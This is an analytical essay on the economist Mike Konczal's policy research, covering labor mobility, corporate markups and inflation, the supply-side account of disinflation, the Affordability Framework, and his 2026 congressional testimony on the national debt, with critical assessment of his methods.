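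Cash helps people pay for what they need, but they still have to buy it in the market. A commenter on Farrell's review thought this was often fine. The commenter wrote that money solves hunger without the government providing food, while health care needs public provision because the market for it fails. On this view, the choice depends on how well each market works, much more than on how badly people need the good. Konczal would say that a working market can still leave people dependent, but the example of food is awkward for his argument.

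Barker asked whether free programs were a handout to the rich, who would get free college too. Konczal replied that the question assumes the government's job is only to keep the poor above some minimum. He added that public programs benefit from having everyone in them.

Konczal doesn't reject cash benefits. His list of things the government should provide includes social insurance, and Social Security pays its benefits in cash. When asked about capitalism, he judged basic income by whether it would make people more or less dependent on markets. He said that Milton Friedman and Charles Murray had wanted a basic income so that the government could get rid of Medicare. But he called it "fantastic" to provide incomes for children, carers, and elderly or disabled people, because capitalism will not do that for most of them.

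## Policy reports and congressional testimony

*Rewriting the Rules of the American Economy* (2015), by lead author Joseph Stiglitz with Konczal and others, argues that inequality had grown largely because of choices about laws and institutions, such as tax rates, union rights, financial regulation and the Federal Reserve's priorities, and that different choices could reduce it. This idea is behind most of Konczal's later research. The paper draws on existing research and doesn't test the idea on new data. Because technology and trade were changing over the same decades as the laws, a survey like this can make the argument plausible but can't show how much of the inequality the laws caused.

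### Why fewer Americans changed jobs

In *Declining Entrepreneurship, Labor Mobility, and Business Dynamism* (2016), Konczal and the economist Marshall Steinbaum asked why Americans had been starting fewer companies and changing jobs less often since about 2000. Many researchers blamed barriers such as licensing rules that keep people out of an occupation, or zoning that makes it expensive to move to a city with good jobs.

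Konczal and Steinbaum found that earnings had fallen most in the metropolitan areas and industries where mobility had fallen most, and that the typical raise for switching jobs had stagnated or shrunk. If barriers like these were making it harder to switch jobs, employers would have to compete for the few people who still did, and those people would get bigger raises. Konczal and Steinbaum therefore concluded that employers wanted fewer workers. People with no outside offers stay where they are and have less leverage to ask for more money. They also hesitate to start a company, because they may not find another job if it fails.

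The wage test is good evidence against barriers as the main explanation, but it reveals much less about why demand for workers was weak. Konczal and Steinbaum suspected low taxes on high earners and a permissive attitude to mergers, but left that for future research. *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit* offers a rival explanation that their test wasn't designed to detect, attributing roughly two-thirds of the decline in startups to slower growth in the labor supply.

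The pandemic recovery was a rough test of the demand-side account. According to the Economic Innovation Group, 3 percent of the workforce quit in November 2021 alone, matching the record, and applications to start businesses likely to hire people were 37 percent higher that year than in 2019. The account predicts such increases after a huge stimulus, although the pandemic also changed where and how people worked. The recovery also brought the worst inflation in forty years.

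### Inflation and corporate markups

Consumer prices rose by nearly 6 percent during 2021 on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, against a target of 2 percent. Economists such as Jason Furman and Lawrence Summers blamed excess demand, arguing that the American Rescue Plan and low interest rates had raised spending beyond what the economy could supply. They could point to large household savings, record job openings and higher inflation than in Europe. An opinion piece in The Dallas Express argued that if supply problems were the main cause, output should have fallen as prices rose, but it kept growing.

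The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, replied that an overheated economy should be producing far more than its long-run capacity, and that output in 2023 was almost exactly what forecasters had predicted before the pandemic. This doesn't rule out overheating, because if broken supply chains had temporarily reduced what the economy could produce, a normal level of output could still have exceeded that reduced capacity.

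Konczal also examined a third possible cause of inflation, that firms had raised prices by more than their costs. For *Prices, Profits, and Power* (2022), he and Niko Lusiani, who ran the Roosevelt Institute's work on corporate power, studied the accounts of 3,698 companies. They estimated each firm's markup, the ratio of its price to the cost of producing one more unit. Companies don't report that cost, so Konczal and Lusiani divided sales by the cost of goods sold and multiplied by 0.85, an average from earlier research. A company with $200 million in sales and $100 million in direct costs would have a markup of 1.7.

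The average markup, weighted by sales, rose to 1.72 in 2021, from an average of 1.56 in the 2010s. Both the level and the one-year increase were the largest since 1955. Net profit margins rose to 9.5 percent, from an average of 6 percent in the 2010s. Konczal and Lusiani thought the pattern fitted all three explanations. Markups rose at many kinds of firm, as they would if demand were strong everywhere. They rose much more in some industries than in others, which suggested supply problems. And firms with size-adjusted markups 10 percent higher before the pandemic raised them by a further 1.6 to 2.7 percent, which Konczal and Lusiani read as a sign of market power.

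The last finding is the least reliable. To adjust for size, Konczal and Lusiani multiplied both each firm's old markup and its increase by the firm's share of total sales. If two firms both go from a markup of 1.5 to 1.6, and one has ten times the sales of the other, the adjustment gives the larger firm ten times the old markup and ten times the increase. High markups then seem to predict big increases even though the two firms behaved identically. Konczal and Lusiani acknowledged that using sales might introduce a bias and got the same results when they measured size by costs, but that doesn't remove this problem. Without any size adjustment, the relationship was slightly negative. Their data also covered only publicly traded companies, which tend to be older and larger than most.

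The jump in markups itself is much harder to dismiss, and Konczal testified about it to a House Oversight subcommittee that September. In *Why Market Power Matters for Inflation*, Konczal (2022) said that profits accounted for 40 percent of the price increases at nonfinancial corporations during the recovery and wages for 22 percent, compared with 11 and 62 percent over the previous forty years. He called profits "just one reason" for high inflation and argued that markups this high could fall with little economic harm. He wanted tougher competition policy alongside measures on supply and demand.

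These shares show where the money went but not why prices rose. When there are more buyers than cars, dealers make more profit whether or not they have gained market power. Still, the figures are decent evidence against a wage-price spiral, in which wages and prices keep pushing each other up.

### Sorting supply from demand

By mid-2023, inflation was falling fast. The excess-demand view implied that this would cost many people their jobs. Economists often describe the trade-off with a Phillips curve, an equation that links inflation to unemployment. Konczal (2023), in *Supply-Side Expansion Has Driven the Decline in Inflation*, estimated one on data from the 1970s to 2019:

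inflation = 0.53 × last quarter's inflation + 0.23 × inflation the quarter before + 0.30 × expected inflation − 0.11 × (unemployment − its natural rate) − 0.15

On these numbers, an extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by about a ninth of a point. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, had dropped by 1.5 points, and Konczal calculated that under the model this would have required a 13.5-point rise in unemployment. That figure is too high because it counts only the first quarter's effect. In the same equation, lower inflation in one quarter also lowers it in the next, so a lasting rise of a little over three points would eventually be enough if expectations didn't change. Even that would have put about five million people out of work. Unemployment actually averaged 3.6 percent in 2023.

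Konczal then asked whether price growth had slowed because people were buying less or because there was more to buy. He adapted a method from Adam Shapiro, an economist at the San Francisco Fed. Falling demand slows growth in both prices and the quantities sold, while expanding supply slows price growth but lets people buy more.

In an invented example, bicycle prices rise at 6 percent and the quantity sold at 1 percent in the six months to December 2022. In the six months to July 2023, prices rise at 2 percent and quantity at 4 percent. Price growth has slowed by four points and quantity growth has sped up by three, so Konczal would count bicycles as a case of expanding supply. If quantity had instead shrunk by 2 percent, he would count them as a case of falling demand. Prices don't have to fall in either case. If bicycles made up 1 percent of spending, they would add 0.04 points to the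 total slowdown.

Konczal did this for 123 categories of core spending. He also ran a version that excluded items whose quantities had barely changed, because the method can't reliably separate supply from demand for those items.

| Share of the slowdown in inflation | Supply expanding | Demand falling | Quantity almost unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All core items | 73% | 27% | not separated |
| Goods | 87% | 13% | not separated |
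| Services | 66% | 34% | not separated |
| All core items, second version | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Services, second version | 26% | 38% | 36% |

The headline figure of 73 percent was reasonably robust to the choice of dates. Across 42 combinations of dates, supply's median share in services was 62 percent. For the 28 categories that usually respond most to the state of the economy, supply's share was 79 percent.

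The second version supports the supply explanation much less. Supply and demand have almost equal shares overall, and demand has the larger share in services, which worried the Fed most. The two versions aren't perfectly comparable, because the second seems to weight items by spending alone and not by how much their prices slowed. But the gap between them matters more than the choice of dates, because so much of the supply share came from items whose quantities hardly moved. Konczal listed several possible reasons for this, including supply and demand shifts that canceled out and the Fed's influence on what firms expected. So "the majority" of the slowdown came from supply only if these ambiguous items are counted as supply.

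The brief was nevertheless a success. Axios summed it up as "It's the supply side, stupid," and a New York Times column, *How Goldilocks Came to the U.S. Economy* (2023), called it important. Konczal used the findings to argue that the Fed should stop raising rates, according to Roosevelt Forward's *What the Fed Should Know about Disinflation* (2023). The Fed held rates steady that month and didn't raise them again before it began cutting them a year later.

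White House economists reached similar conclusions. In August the Council of Economic Advisers (2023) estimated that easing supply chains by one point on a standard index lowered core goods inflation by more than half a percentage point, even two years later. In November the council (2023) noted that unemployment had stayed below 4 percent for 21 months in a row, the longest run in over fifty years. The council worked for the president whose stimulus was being judged, but the unemployment figures aren't in doubt. The prediction that inflation could fall only with mass unemployment was wrong.

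Excess demand may still have had much to do with inflation. Konczal's brief was about why inflation fell, and his method is hard to reconcile with supply alone explaining why it rose, since prices and output had both been going up. *Inflation the last two years was mainly about demand, not supply* made the case for demand against another Roosevelt Institute paper, by Stiglitz and Ira Regmi. The cause of the fall is also debatable. If the economy was so overheated that a small drop in spending had a large effect on prices, the Fed could have lowered inflation without much unemployment. Konczal acknowledged evidence for this, including slower wage growth, fewer job openings and a 14 percent drop in residential investment. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the Fed had left rates alone.

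The 2023 brief doesn't mention markups, which Konczal had raised with Congress a year earlier. He may have thought they fell as supply recovered, as he had said they could, but he didn't check.

His other major publication that year was *Sea Change: How a New Economics Went Mainstream*, which the Roosevelt Institute ranked among its most important. It describes how economic ideas gained acceptance, including many that the institute had spent years promoting.

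### The Affordability Framework

At ESP, Konczal turned from the inflation rate to the cost of living. Rent and child care can remain unaffordable when inflation falls, because prices are still rising, just more slowly. In the Affordability Framework, published on 21 October 2025, Konczal and Becky Chao divided the causes of unaffordability into "broken markets," which make things too expensive, and "broken incomes," which leave people unable to pay even when markets work well.

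Hearing aids are a good example of a broken market. In 2017 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to write rules by 2020 allowing cheaper hearing aids to be sold over the counter. The agency didn't finish until 2022, partly because dominant manufacturers used the long comment period to lobby for weaker rules. Konczal and Chao call such companies "gatekeepers," a term they also use for homeowners who block new housing.

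Child care shows how incomes can fall short. A year of full-time care for one child costs between $6,868 and $28,356, depending on the state or city. The federal benchmark for affordable care is 7 percent of household income, so a family would need to earn between $98,114 and $405,085 for that care to meet it. Parents also tend to pay for child care early in their careers, when they earn least. More competition between child care centers might lower the price a little, but it wouldn't change when parents have to pay.

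The Framework is partly a reply to *Abundance*, the 2025 book in which Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argued for removing obstacles to building and producing more. Chao and Konczal accepted much of this for housing, but they argued that many bottlenecks exist "because a gatekeeper wants them to be there," and that extra supply alone won't fix child care or health care. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rising inequality is the root of affordability problems* puts far more weight on incomes than the Framework does and blames policies that held down wages.

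The Framework also shows a clear change in Konczal's emphasis. In 2016 he rejected licensing and housing restrictions as explanations for declining mobility. In the Framework, he and Chao describe licensing as a barrier to new businesses and cite an estimate that restrictive zoning costs workers about $3,700 a year. That estimate depends on zoning keeping people out of productive cities. The two positions are compatible, since a barrier can raise prices without explaining a trend that began in 2000.

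The Framework's diagnosis is sensible but hard to disprove, because it names six causes, three for markets and three for incomes, and nearly any high price will fit at least one of them. Konczal and Chao deliberately didn't single out one main cause or recommend policies for particular markets, so a reader can't use the Framework to decide what to fix first.

They began to fill that gap with a housing report, *Building Affordability* (Chao, Konczal and Resnikoff, 2026), which proposed zoning and building code reform, social housing, industrial policy, more cash support for households and stronger tenant protections. *Solving America's Housing Crisis* (Economic Security Project, 2026), a summary of the report, reports that rents have risen by more than 20 percent after inflation since 2000, and home prices by roughly 65 percent. A press release of 10 June, *Introducing Building Affordability*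 (Economic Security Project, 2026), gives Konczal's title as vice president of policy and research, so he seems to have been promoted around this time.

### Testimony on the national debt

On 14 May 2026, Konczal spoke at a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on the national debt. The chairman, Eric Burlison, wanted to rein in "reckless spending," according to his office's *Burlison Leads Roundtable on Lowering the National Debt* (2026). Konczal argued that tax cuts were the problem.

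He started with the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. He cited an estimate that, under the law and President Trump's tariffs combined, the poorest tenth of households lose more than $2,000 a year and the richest tenth gain nearly $10,000. He also called the law's new Medicaid paperwork a wasteful "time tax" on eligible people.

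Konczal said that if Congress wanted to find real waste, it should look at the roughly $700 billion in taxes that people owe but don't pay each year, and at $80 billion to $140 billion in annual overpayments to private Medicare Advantage plans. On regulation, he argued that businesses hate uncertainty more than rules. His examples of uncertainty included the government's 10 percent stake in Intel and the Defense Department's decision to label the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

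Konczal's main evidence on the debt was a 2012 CBO projection that the deficit would be 1.8 percent of GDP in 2025. The actual figure was 5.8 percent. Spending on programs was slightly below the projection, at 19.9 percent of GDP instead of 20.6, but revenue was far below it, at 17.2 percent instead of 21.6. He concluded that "the entire gap is a revenue story."

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the starting point. The CBO has to assume that current law will take effect, which in 2012 meant that the Bush tax cuts would expire. Revenue of 21.6 percent of GDP would have been more than the federal government has ever collected. In *Did Tax Cuts Cause Rising Deficits?*, Michel describes the same history from the opposing view, in which tax cuts kept revenue flat as a share of the economy while spending kept growing.

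Konczal also cited an estimate that without the Bush and Trump tax cuts the debt would be about 55 percent of GDP instead of 100 percent. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which he cited on Medicare Advantage, attributed the debt to a wider range of causes. It traced 37 percentage points of the 2023 debt ratio to major tax cuts, 33 to spending increases and Medicare expansions, and 28 to the responses to the Great Recession and COVID-19. The Center for American Progress attributed more than 90 percent of the increase in the debt ratio to tax cuts, but only by leaving out the cost of the two crises. When Senator Patty Murray called Republican tax cuts the biggest driver of the debt since 2001, Jacobson (2025) rated the claim half true in the PolitiFact fact-check *Is Sen. Patty Murray right…*, partly because Democrats had supported several of the cuts.

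The most serious challenge at the roundtable was that spending would outgrow revenue. In the American Action Forum's *Testimony on Federal Debt*, the group's president, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, projected that Social Security would grow by 5.1 percent a year and Medicare by 6.5 percent, but revenue by only 4 percent. With a tax increase, the deficit would shrink at first and then grow again. Konczal's answer to the charge of runaway spending was that Congress had known for decades that the baby boomers would retire, but he didn't explain how revenue could keep up with the programs' growth. Eliminating Medicare Advantage overpayments would cover only about 7 percent of a $2 trillion annual deficit, even by the highest estimate, and no government collects all the tax it is owed.
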